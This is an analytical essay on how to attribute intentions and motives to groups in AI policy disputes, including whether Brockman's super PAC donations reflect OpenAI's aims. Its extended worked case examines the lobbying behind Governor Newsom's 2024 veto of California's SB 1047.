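Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should oppose a bill if and only if the bill is both costly and useless. Two directors think it is costly and two think it is useless, but only one thinks it is both. The majority views on the two reasons imply that the company should oppose the bill, but a majority votes not to. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. The directors can escape it by voting only on the two reasons and letting the results determine the company's position. The company will then oppose the bill even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. A group's position can therefore differ from what most of its members want, and one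 director's private email may not reveal the company's reasons.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle concluded in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, that the idea of a single "legislative intent" behind a statute is a contradiction in terms. Each member may have a clear intention, but the majorities they form can conflict. One majority may prefer a strict bill to a mild one, another may prefer the mild bill to no bill, and a third may prefer no bill to the strict one. The result then depends on the order of the votes and who controls that order.

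*Inside Congress's Mind* finds similar doubts in schools of legal interpretation that disagree about much else. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, accepts that Congress has no collective intention, but argues that this is because Congress lacks the kind of delegation found in a corporation, rather than because its members' intentions are hard to add up. Other legal scholars reply that legislatures plainly make decisions, and that their rules and debates show what those decisions mean.

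List and Pettit's conditions and Doerfler's argument both imply that a company can have intentions, because its board and officers can decide on its behalf and its staff carry out the decision. Leading the Future can have intentions for the same reason. "Silicon Valley" and "Big Tech" usually can't, because nobody has the authority to commit all their companies to a position. "Effective altruists" have no body that decides for all of them, though a foundation run by effective altruists can make its own decisions.

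A loose group can come to share a limited aim, as the railroad presidents did when they set up a committee to fight the truckers. Someone who writes that "Big Tech wanted the bill dead" should therefore be able to name the companies that wanted this, or the committee that decided it for them.

### Whether Brockman's donations speak for OpenAI

OpenAI has officers who can act for it, so it could have made Leading the Future its own project. But its officers can also spend their own money for their own reasons, and the two roles are easy to confuse. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned a personal gift of $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to the press (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic, by contrast, gave its $40 million to Public First Action as a company, so the gift is clearly Anthropic's, though its motive can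 still be disputed.

Brockman's support for Leading the Future was public from the group's launch in August 2025. He and his wife each gave $12.5 million that year, according to Gizmodo, and Fortune (2025) described the money as his own. OpenAI has repeatedly said it was not involved. On June 1, it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".

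Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, makes the fullest case that the group is OpenAI's in practice. It cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early talks with Andreessen Horowitz about promoting policies that suited the industry. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in the group's daily decisions and had given it no feedback since it launched.

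The table sets out what would make Leading the Future the company's project, and what reporters have established so far.

| Evidence that would show it | What is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paid the group, or repaid the Brockmans | OpenAI denies funding it, but Build American AI's director named the company as a funder in a text message |
| OpenAI's board or officers decided to create it | Two senior executives joined the early talks, but in what capacity is unclear |
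| OpenAI's staff worked on it | Lehane helped to set it up |
| OpenAI can direct or stop it | OpenAI denies directing it |
| OpenAI's lobbyists use the gift as the company's own | A policy strategist says that congressional offices treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's |

Lehane's role is the best evidence of the company's involvement, since political strategy is his job at OpenAI. It is also hard to reconcile with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to WIRED in May 2026 that the company had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI. Lehane may have helped in his own time, or the spokesperson may have meant only the period since the launch. Emails from OpenAI's files, or a report on the project to its board, could settle the question.

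The other clues are weaker. Brockman told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. That is evidence of what he believed, but a founder can believe a private gift helps the company even if the company didn't authorize it. The strategist, Dave Kasten, was describing what people in Washington assume, and they could be mistaken. Theodore Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, observed that a personal donation lets a company "have it both ways", because it can disown the gift or claim credit for it as convenient. An aide's account of an OpenAI lobbyist claiming credit in a meeting would be much better evidence than a general impression.

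OpenAI's employees also objected to the connection. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports on internal messages about the dispute, including one in which the company's chief strategy officer gave staff an advance look at its June statement. Ten days after the company published the statement, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI, and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In July, some OpenAI staff together pledged over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's reversal.

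The reversal doesn't show whether the project was Brockman's or OpenAI's. If it was Brockman's own, his colleagues' complaints could have persuaded him to stop. If OpenAI was secretly behind the group, its executives would also have had a reason to stop once the group became an embarrassment. Nobody would take the employees' $200,000 in donations as OpenAI's support for regulation. Brockman has authority in the company that those employees lack, but a gift from him counts as the company's only if he uses that authority to make it.

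A reporter could safely write that OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped to create it. The evidence doesn't yet show that OpenAI itself funds or runs the group. Obsolete goes much further, concluding that OpenAI's leaders want to "kill regulations using any means necessary" and are using intermediaries to distance the company from dirty tricks done for its benefit. That is a claim about intention, but most of the evidence for it is about which people know or have helped each other.

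### How people see their opponents' motives

People in a conflict tend to think better of their own side's motives than of their opponents'. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five surveys and experiments on this tendency. In the first, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated how much love and hate motivate one of the two parties to engage in conflict. "Love" meant empathy, compassion and kindness towards the party's own members, and "hate" meant dislike, indifference and hatred towards members of the other party. The researchers then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why people on each side supported attacks across the Gaza border.

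| Who gave the ratings | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought that love moved their own side more than hate did, and that hate moved the other side more. Palestinians saw only a very small difference between love and hate as motives for their own side. In a fourth study, of 498 Israelis, those who attributed more hate to Palestinians were somewhat less willing to negotiate (correlation −0.23), though this doesn't show which attitude caused the other.

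In the fifth study, the researchers tested a remedy by offering some of 331 American partisans money for judging the opposing party accurately. Those without the offer rated hate as the party's motive at 5.27 and love at 3.89, while those with the offer rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70. The money may have made people think harder, or they may have guessed which answer the researchers would reward.

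Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency, not necessarily an error. They did not measure the groups' real motives, and people may flatter their own side as well as misjudge the other. The American samples were also unrepresentative, since they came from an online labour market and only 19% of the first sample leaned Republican.

Later research partly supports this. In the two studies in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, people who felt more threatened by the other group rated its motives more negatively, but didn't rate their own group's motives differently. Both sides of the AI debate feel threatened, since some people fear the companies will cause a catastrophe and others fear regulation will ruin their businesses. But people in this debate accuse each other of greed more often than hatred, and the experiments didn't ask about greed.

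Opponents also don't always assume the worst of each other. Dolan (2022), in *Democrats and Republicans see each other as “more stupid than evil”*, describes research in which partisans disparaged the other party's intelligence more than its morality. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had football fans and party supporters play a game in which they could help their own group with or without harming a rival one. Most were reluctant to harm the rival group unless the two groups were divided on moral grounds. In two studies of 1,354 American partisans, *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context* found only a weak link between moral contempt for the other party and hostile behaviour towards it.

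### Reading intention into ambiguous acts

An observer may also see a plan where there was only an accident. Rosset, in *It's no accident*, proposed that people judge all actions to be intentional by default and need some effort to think otherwise. Participants in the study read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether each described something people do on purpose or by accident. They judged more of the actions to be deliberate when they had to answer quickly, according to Shortcogs, a website about cognitive biases.

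But *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found no such effect of time pressure. Its participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions. The link with conspiracy theories is also uncertain. *Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015) found in two studies that people who read intention into ambiguous events were more inclined to believe in conspiracies, but *The Ant and the Grasshopper* notes that not every study finds this correlation.

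A related finding has held up better. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme. Of those asked, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said the help was intentional.

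In 2018 Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found a stronger effect. The effect may not be universal, since the Persian-language paper *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* did not find it in an Iranian sample. It also depends on the answers available. According to *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), people rarely call a bad side effect intentional if they can instead say that the person caused it knowingly.

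That distinction is useful in disputes over AI bills. Suppose a company fights a bill to protect its profits, and its executives expect AI to be less safe as a result. A critic can fairly write that they knowingly made AI less safe. But to write that they set out to do so, the critic would need evidence that they wanted AI to be less safe.

### When charity is misplaced

Philosophers recommend charity, which means choosing the most reasonable interpretation of an opponent that the evidence allows. It is a sensible correction for the tendency that Waytz and colleagues found, but if critics always accept innocent explanations, a dishonest organisation can avoid blame by continuing to supply them.

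Obsolete describes a test of this kind. In the spring of 2026, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's work. This explanation is plausible, because campaign contractors often hire other contractors, and the broadband companies apparently did not know how their contractors had gathered comments.

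Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that pretended to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and posted violent images, including one of an assault rifle. If the organisation knowingly ran both, it was inventing an extremist to discredit its opponents, and a professed concern for good policy would not explain that. An investigator would still have to find out who knew, but a claim of ignorance would be less credible this time because the first incident gave the organisation a reason to check what its vendors were doing.

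Assuming good faith is therefore a starting point that evidence can overturn. Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking harmed health, but their own files showed that they knew it did, so it would have been wrong to keep assuming their good faith after reading those files.

### Evidence that can establish a motive

Private statements from the time of a decision are usually the best evidence, especially if the writer had no reason to mislead the recipient. The railroad executives who discussed making their allies appear "completely nonrailroad inspired" were speaking among themselves. Brockman's message to staff is less useful because he was writing to unhappy employees and had reason to sound sorry. He also explained only why he was stopping the donations, which he said had become a distraction, and not why he made them in the first place. A message from 2025 in which he told Lehane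 or Andreessen Horowitz what the money was for would be much better evidence.

Conduct can also reveal a motive if it would undermine the professed one or do nothing to serve it. Leading the Future's spokesperson told Rozen that the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". One of its candidates, Andy Barr of Kentucky, supports a federal law that would block state AI rules, and two others oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. Backing these candidates fits the group's stated aim, but it would also fit a wish for as little regulation as possible. A better test would be how the group treats a candidate who wants to replace state laws with strict federal ones. Heavy spending against that candidate would make its stated aim hard to believe. Similarly, an executive who campaigns for a rule that would cost the company money gives some evidence of sincerity.

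Stated principles can be tested in the same way. In its June statement, OpenAI wrote that groups working on AI policy should "not use tactics like astroturfing". Two months earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI was the only funder of a child safety coalition whose website did not mention the company. The statement may have been hypocritical, or OpenAI may have learned from the embarrassment. Readers can judge this better by seeing how OpenAI presents its next coalition than by guessing now.

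The third kind of evidence is private knowledge that contradicts a public claim. If a company told legislators that a bill would drive it out of the state, while its own analysts had found that compliance would cost little, the analysis would prove bad faith. Similarly, OpenAI's files could contradict its claim to have no visibility into Leading the Future if they contained the group's confidential plans. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a May 2026 interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He could have learned of them from the super PAC's public filings, so the remark does not show that he had inside knowledge.

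## A worked case: the veto of California's SB 1047

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, the bill's supporters blamed the technology industry. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, as saying its failure showed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* made the charge in its title, and Jacobin attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign. All three claims are about what caused the veto. Anyone who calls the defeat "orchestrated" is also claiming that the opponents had a plan, and perhaps that they hid who was behind it.

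### The bill and its amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to prevent AI disasters. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

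The bill required a developer to write a safety plan and build a way to shut down such a model before training it. The developer then had to test the model, take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and keep the model off the market if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

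Wiener amended the bill several times. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, traces the main changes. The original bill defined covered models by computing power alone, and Wiener added the $100 million threshold so that the law wouldn't reach small companies as computing became cheaper. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied for centuries. He removed the threat of prosecution for perjury and left only civil liability for lying to the state. He replaced a planned regulatory division with a smaller board.

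Anthropic asked for the most important change, which limited the attorney general's power to punish careless safety practices before they caused harm. Brookings took this to mean the state could no longer sue until a disaster was imminent. But the final text still listed injunctions among the remedies for a violation, so the attorney general might have been able to act earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
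| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| May 2024 | The Senate passes it 32–1 |
| June 20 | Wiener narrows the shutdown duty |
| July | Start-up founders question Wiener at a Y Combinator event |
| August 15 | Eight House Democrats ask Newsom for a veto |
| August 16 | Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposes the bill |
| August 19 and 22 | The legislature publishes the last amended versions |
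| August 28 and 29 | The Assembly and then the Senate pass the bill |
| September 9 | The legislature sends it to Newsom |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener |

### The opponents and what they stood to lose

More than 150 organisations and people opposed SB 1047, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The table gives the main arguments of each kind of opponent. Many of these arguments come from letters and interviews quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* and Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's arguments.

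| Opponent | Main objection | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Developers would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models | Returns on its AI companies, including OpenAI |
| Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups | Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Returns on its start-ups and on OpenAI |
| Meta | Developers would be afraid to release open-source models | Compliance costs, and liability for its open Llama models |
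| Google | California would become one of the worst places to develop AI | Compliance costs and liability |
| OpenAI | The federal government should set the rules, and companies might leave California | Compliance costs and liability |
| Trade groups such as Chamber of Progress | The bill was based on "science fiction fantasies" and burdened new developers | Their members' money |
| Academics such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng | Research needs open models, and the state should regulate uses of AI instead | Access to open models and, for some, the value of their own companies |
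| Open-source developers such as Mozilla | Developers would be liable for what others did with their models | Free models to build on |
| Eight House Democrats | Safety standards were immature, and the bill ignored present harms | Jobs in their districts and donors' support |

These interests are enough to explain most opponents' objections without assuming a central plan. Mozilla's objection is harder to attribute to its own costs, because Mozilla described itself as a non-profit that builds on other people's open models. Its president, Mark Surman, said it supported AI regulation but not this bill.

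The investors' account of themselves is less convincing. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to speak for small companies and said the bill was a way for market leaders to shut out competitors. But both firms owned stakes in OpenAI, and no large technology company had publicly supported the bill when they made this argument, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

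### The supporters' own campaign

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. More than a hundred employees of leading AI companies also backed it. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

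The bill's supporters were organised too. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and spoke to anonymous insiders, says the sponsors combined their separate goals. The safety groups wanted protection against catastrophes, and Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to support the bill. The American Prospect reported that Musk endorsed it days after talking to Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had helped write the bill and advised Musk's AI company. If contact and joint planning made opposition illegitimate, they would make this support illegitimate too.

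Both sides also used polls to argue their case. In an August poll, the California Chamber of Commerce told voters that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats. 28% then supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had found 77% support in May, and a group that favours AI regulation found between 59% and 70% in three later surveys. The most useful poll, with wording that people from both sides had worked out together, found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond the question they heard, but the result makes it hard to argue that Newsom was following public opinion.

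### Shared positions, contact and agreement

Most large AI companies and technology investors opposed the bill, so the claim of a shared position is mostly true. But some opposed it more firmly than others. Transformer cites an Assembly committee analysis that listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill, and Meta as having "concerns". Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then leaned towards support.

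The opponents also acted at similar times, but the legislature's timetable explains much of this, since anyone who wanted to stop the bill had good reason to act in August. The House Democrats wrote to Newsom on August 15, the day an Assembly committee was due to decide whether the bill could proceed. The Chamber of Commerce publicised its poll just before the final votes.

Clear evidence also shows contact and agreement within particular groups. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz each collected a letter of opposition from more than a hundred start-ups, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Representative Zoe Lofgren organised the letter from the House Democrats. Andreessen Horowitz also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. A legislator who received a hundred copies should have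 treated them as one argument that a hundred people were willing to send.

Trade association membership proves much less. Transformer found that seven major AI companies either lobbied against the bill or belonged to associations that did, but warned that members don't always share an association's position. Anthropic was one of the seven, yet it eventually told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, so an investigator relying on membership lists would have wrongly counted it as an opponent.

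Anthropic's change of position is also evidence against a binding agreement across the industry. So is Musk's endorsement, since he owned an AI company that the bill might have covered. There is no report that the other companies punished Anthropic or Musk.

The American Prospect wrongly suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had seen the Chamber's poll data early, which would have been evidence of contact between two parts of the opposition. It later withdrew the suggestion and apologised. The remaining public evidence shows several open coalitions with overlapping members, but no common plan that included the investors, the large developers and the members of Congress.

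### Lobbyists, donations and undisclosed interests

Opponents certainly paid for lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a friend and adviser of Newsom's, to argue for a veto. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, also hired a lobbyist close to the governor. These contracts show that the two firms wanted access to Newsom, but they don't show what he thought of their arguments.

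The largest sum in this case could easily be mistaken for spending against SB 1047. Google reported more than $10.7 million of lobbying from July to September 2024, which CalMatters (2024) called the largest quarterly total in a decade. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* reports that $9.75 million of it went to two associations that advertised against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for everything else, and Google lobbied on more than 30 bills. Wiener had reason to emphasise Google's efforts, but said of its lobbying against SB 1047 at the Capitol, "It was not a tidal wave of activity". He thought Google had focused on the journalism bills and had campaigned against his own mostly online.

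Donations are also weaker evidence than they look. The American Prospect counted $4.2 million in career contributions to Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna from AI companies, their investors and software companies whose associations opposed the bill. The sum includes gifts from the companies' employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many voters and donors work in technology, so they would probably have received a lot of this money even if nobody had tried to buy their opposition.

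The best evidence of concealment is a Fortune article in which Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed the bill without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company, which was worth more than $1 billion. Readers should have been told, because they were likely to take her for an independent academic. But the investment doesn't show that the firm asked for the article or saw it in advance. Li had her own reasons to object, including a long-standing interest in academic research that depends on open models.

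A rough calculation can start from the same range as before, a 5% to 30% chance that a hidden sponsor directed some of the opposition. Suppose Li's undisclosed financial tie is twice as likely if Andreessen Horowitz was secretly steering critics as if it wasn't. Reporters hostile to the firm have also had two years to find a contract, an edited draft or a former employee willing to talk, and their published accounts contain none. Suppose this absence is 70% as likely if there was a hidden sponsor as if there wasn't. Together, the two ratios multiply the odds by 1.4, which raises the range only slightly, to between 7% and 38%.

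### Four misleading claims about the bill

Brookings identified four claims that it considered misrepresentations. Several opponents said that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". The claim was false because the bill's text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

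Y Combinator circulated a letter, which more than 130 founders signed, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was also false, but it distorted a real provision. At the time, the bill required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, so they could have been prosecuted for knowingly lying in them, but not for an honest mistake about what a model might do.

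Opponents also claimed that the bill regulated small companies. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and Chamber of Progress warned of severe penalties for new developers. But a start-up that never trained a model above the cost thresholds would have had no duties as a developer. It might still have suffered if large developers had stopped releasing free models, and opponents who predicted only that were being fair.

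The fourth claim was that a mandatory "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. When Li made this claim, the bill in one place limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, but in another required a shutdown capability for "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener added the limit there in August. Brookings itself called this case ambiguous, and an honest reader could have made the same mistake.

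### Whether the opponents lied

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Lovely's *Lies and deception* accused Andreessen Horowitz of "outright lies" about the bill. The firm had lawyers and lobbyists who could read the definition of reasonable assurance, and Wiener sent the firm and Y Combinator a letter correcting some of their claims. Anyone who repeated the jail claim after reading that letter was at least careless with the truth. But someone can read a political opponent's correction and sincerely believe it is wrong, especially when it concerns how a court will interpret a new law. An internal memo that explained the perjury clause correctly before the firm published its claim would be strong evidence of lying. The article contains no such document, and the firm didn't respond to its authors.

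Lovely co-wrote this article and wrote the one in The American Prospect, so the two are not independent evidence for an accusation that appears in both.

### Whether the repeated errors had a common source

Lovely describes how the claims spread. Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill would kill open-source AI, and Li said the same in Fortune. Pelosi then cited Li and the House Democrats when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House Democrats in its own letter. Most of these links are public citations, which show that the speakers relied on one another but not that anyone arranged it. Newsom was therefore hearing fewer independent judgements than the number of famous names suggested.

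The link between Andreessen Horowitz and Li is less certain, since both could have misread the same ambiguous clause. An error they were less likely to make independently would be better evidence of a link. The House Democrats wrote that the bill forced companies to follow voluntary guidance from a federal standards agency, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi, a sponsor of the bill, replied that some guidance did exist and that the bill didn't make companies follow it. The final text said only that developers "shall consider" such guidance.

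The American Prospect reported that the Democrats' letter echoed the language of industry lobbyists, but didn't print the passages side by side. An investigator could search earlier industry letters for the mistake about federal guidance. If the mistake appeared first in a private letter to Lofgren's office, the office probably copied it. Copying would still be ordinary lobbying, because legislators often borrow arguments from people who write to them. It would show hidden direction only if the lobbyists had also controlled what the Democrats' letter said.

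### The opponents' best arguments

The bill's opponents had better arguments than the ones Brookings corrected. Surman objected that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable if someone else modified it and caused harm. The bill did require developers to take reasonable care over some modified copies of their models as well as the originals. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, reply that American law already requires companies to take reasonable care that their products don't harm others. A developer that had taken such care would have had a good defence.

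That reply doesn't fully address the worry about open models. Brookings notes that people can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that openly releasing any dangerous model was careless, however well the developer had tested it. Supporters could reasonably say that such a model shouldn't be released, but then they should have admitted that the bill might discourage some open releases. Meta was right to see a threat to the way it does business, even though the bill didn't ban open models.

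The drafting was also poor in places. An early version let a company modify another developer's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Kohler and Klaus criticise the perjury penalties and the unfamiliar legal language of the first drafts. Even the final text had a puzzling definition of the modified copies for which the original developer was responsible. Read literally, it included copies fine-tuned with a limited amount of computing power but at a cost of more than $10 million. That would leave out the cheap modifications that worried both Surman and the bill's supporters. The drafters probably meant to include them, but a court would have had to decide whether the definition did.

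OpenAI and Lofgren argued that Congress should set the rules. A single national law would be simpler for companies, but Congress had passed nothing comparable and showed little sign of doing so. Some opponents sincerely held this view, but for others it was convenient because waiting for Congress meant, in practice, having no law.

### The suspense-file mistake

In August 2024, the bill's supporters also made a mistake, claiming in an online appeal that misinformation and lobbying by big technology companies had left SB 1047 "stalled" in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee had put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds all bills that would cost the state more than about $150,000 until it can compare their costs. The file had 315 bills on it when the committee met on August 15, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The Senate's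 appropriations committee had also put SB 1047 on its suspense file in May, by a vote of 7–0, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records, and the bill then passed the Senate easily.

The committee would have put the bill on the file with or without a lobbying campaign, so this step had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A reader pointed out the mistake and the supporters corrected it. The correction was worth making even though companies really were lobbying against the bill, which led some readers to call the complaint a quibble. Counting this step as evidence would have made a supporter more confident for no reason.

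Lobbying can affect what happens to a bill when it leaves the suspense file. Assembly member Josh Lowenthal said that technology companies had targeted the appropriations process to weaken his social media bill that year. The amendments to that bill closely followed Meta's recommendations. To show something similar for SB 1047, supporters would have needed to compare the committee's changes with each company's requests.

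### Newsom's stated reasons

The legislature passed the bill by roughly three to one in both houses despite the campaign, so the campaign's success depended on Newsom. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

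Newsom's veto message contains none of the four claims that Brookings criticised. He did not say that honest developers might go to jail or that the bill would kill open-source AI. He objected that it covered only large models, not that it regulated start-ups. He also rejected OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". His complaint about high-risk uses does resemble Ng's argument that the state should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology itself. Even if the campaign persuaded Newsom, the reasons he gave do not include its false claims.

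Veto messages are public justifications, however, and the bill's supporters didn't believe this one. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody had opposed the bill for failing to regulate small models, and that Newsom had no plan to regulate them himself. Wiener complained that the governor's office had raised none of these objections while he could still amend the bill. Newsom also vetoed a bill that year requiring human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, but in that case he said he had offered amendments and its backers had refused them.

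### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom had a long record of protecting the technology industry. He had vetoed a similar bill on self-driving trucks in 2023, and told an audience in May 2024 that overregulating AI could put California in "a perilous position". In August 2024, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047, he signed an agreement on AI training with Nvidia's chief executive (California Governor's Office, 2025). These facts suggest he was inclined towards a veto before the campaign reached its height.

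But he didn't always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for children, although trade groups representing Meta, Google and TikTok's owner opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He also signed 17 bills on AI that year. Industry opposition therefore didn't guarantee a veto, though most of the AI bills dealt with specific problems such as deepfakes and would have cost the leading developers less than SB 1047.

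Newsom's political ambitions offer another explanation for the veto. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that a politician considering a run for president would find it "scary" to anger many technology donors. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, also reported that the investor Ron Conway fought the bill. Conway and other technology executives had each given more than $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. This explanation involves industry influence but doesn't require a campaign, because Newsom could have guessed what his donors wanted without anyone contacting him.

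Party leaders gave Newsom another reason to veto the bill. Pelosi, who was close to him, called it "more harmful than helpful", and The American Prospect could find no earlier case in which she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat. White and Korte report that many people saw this as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who wanted Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter for it. If so, part of the pressure on Newsom came from a political rivalry unrelated to AI.

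The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested a simpler explanation in KQED's *California Blinks*. Newsom may have been unable to judge the technical dispute, heard many industry voices call the bill dangerous, and decided that a veto was safer. If so, the number of objections mattered as much as their quality, and Newsom would have been treating a few original arguments, repeated by many opponents, as the independent opinions of dozens of experts.

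Days before the veto, Newsom said that with bills like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Taken literally, this means that he was undecided and that lobbying could have changed his mind. But he may only have been avoiding the question, and some observers found the veto unsurprising. The head of Chamber of Progress had predicted it, and White and Korte called it one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year".

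### Later evidence from SB 53

Newsom promised new safety rules when he vetoed the bill, and he appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on them. The group reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The new law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its annual audits, its shutdown requirement and its provision for damages after a disaster. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

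SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same size threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models is unlikely to have been decisive, since he accepted the same limitation a year later. His request for more evidence is easier to believe, because he commissioned a report and signed SB 53 after receiving it.

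The provisions left out of SB 53 were among those that would have cost developers the most. We would expect this if industry pressure caused the veto, but also if Newsom had always disliked heavy regulation. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reports that the next month he rejected a bill on chatbots and children that technology companies had fought, which also fits both explanations. SB 53 therefore weakens Newsom's stated explanation but doesn't show whether he was responding to a campaign or following his own preferences.

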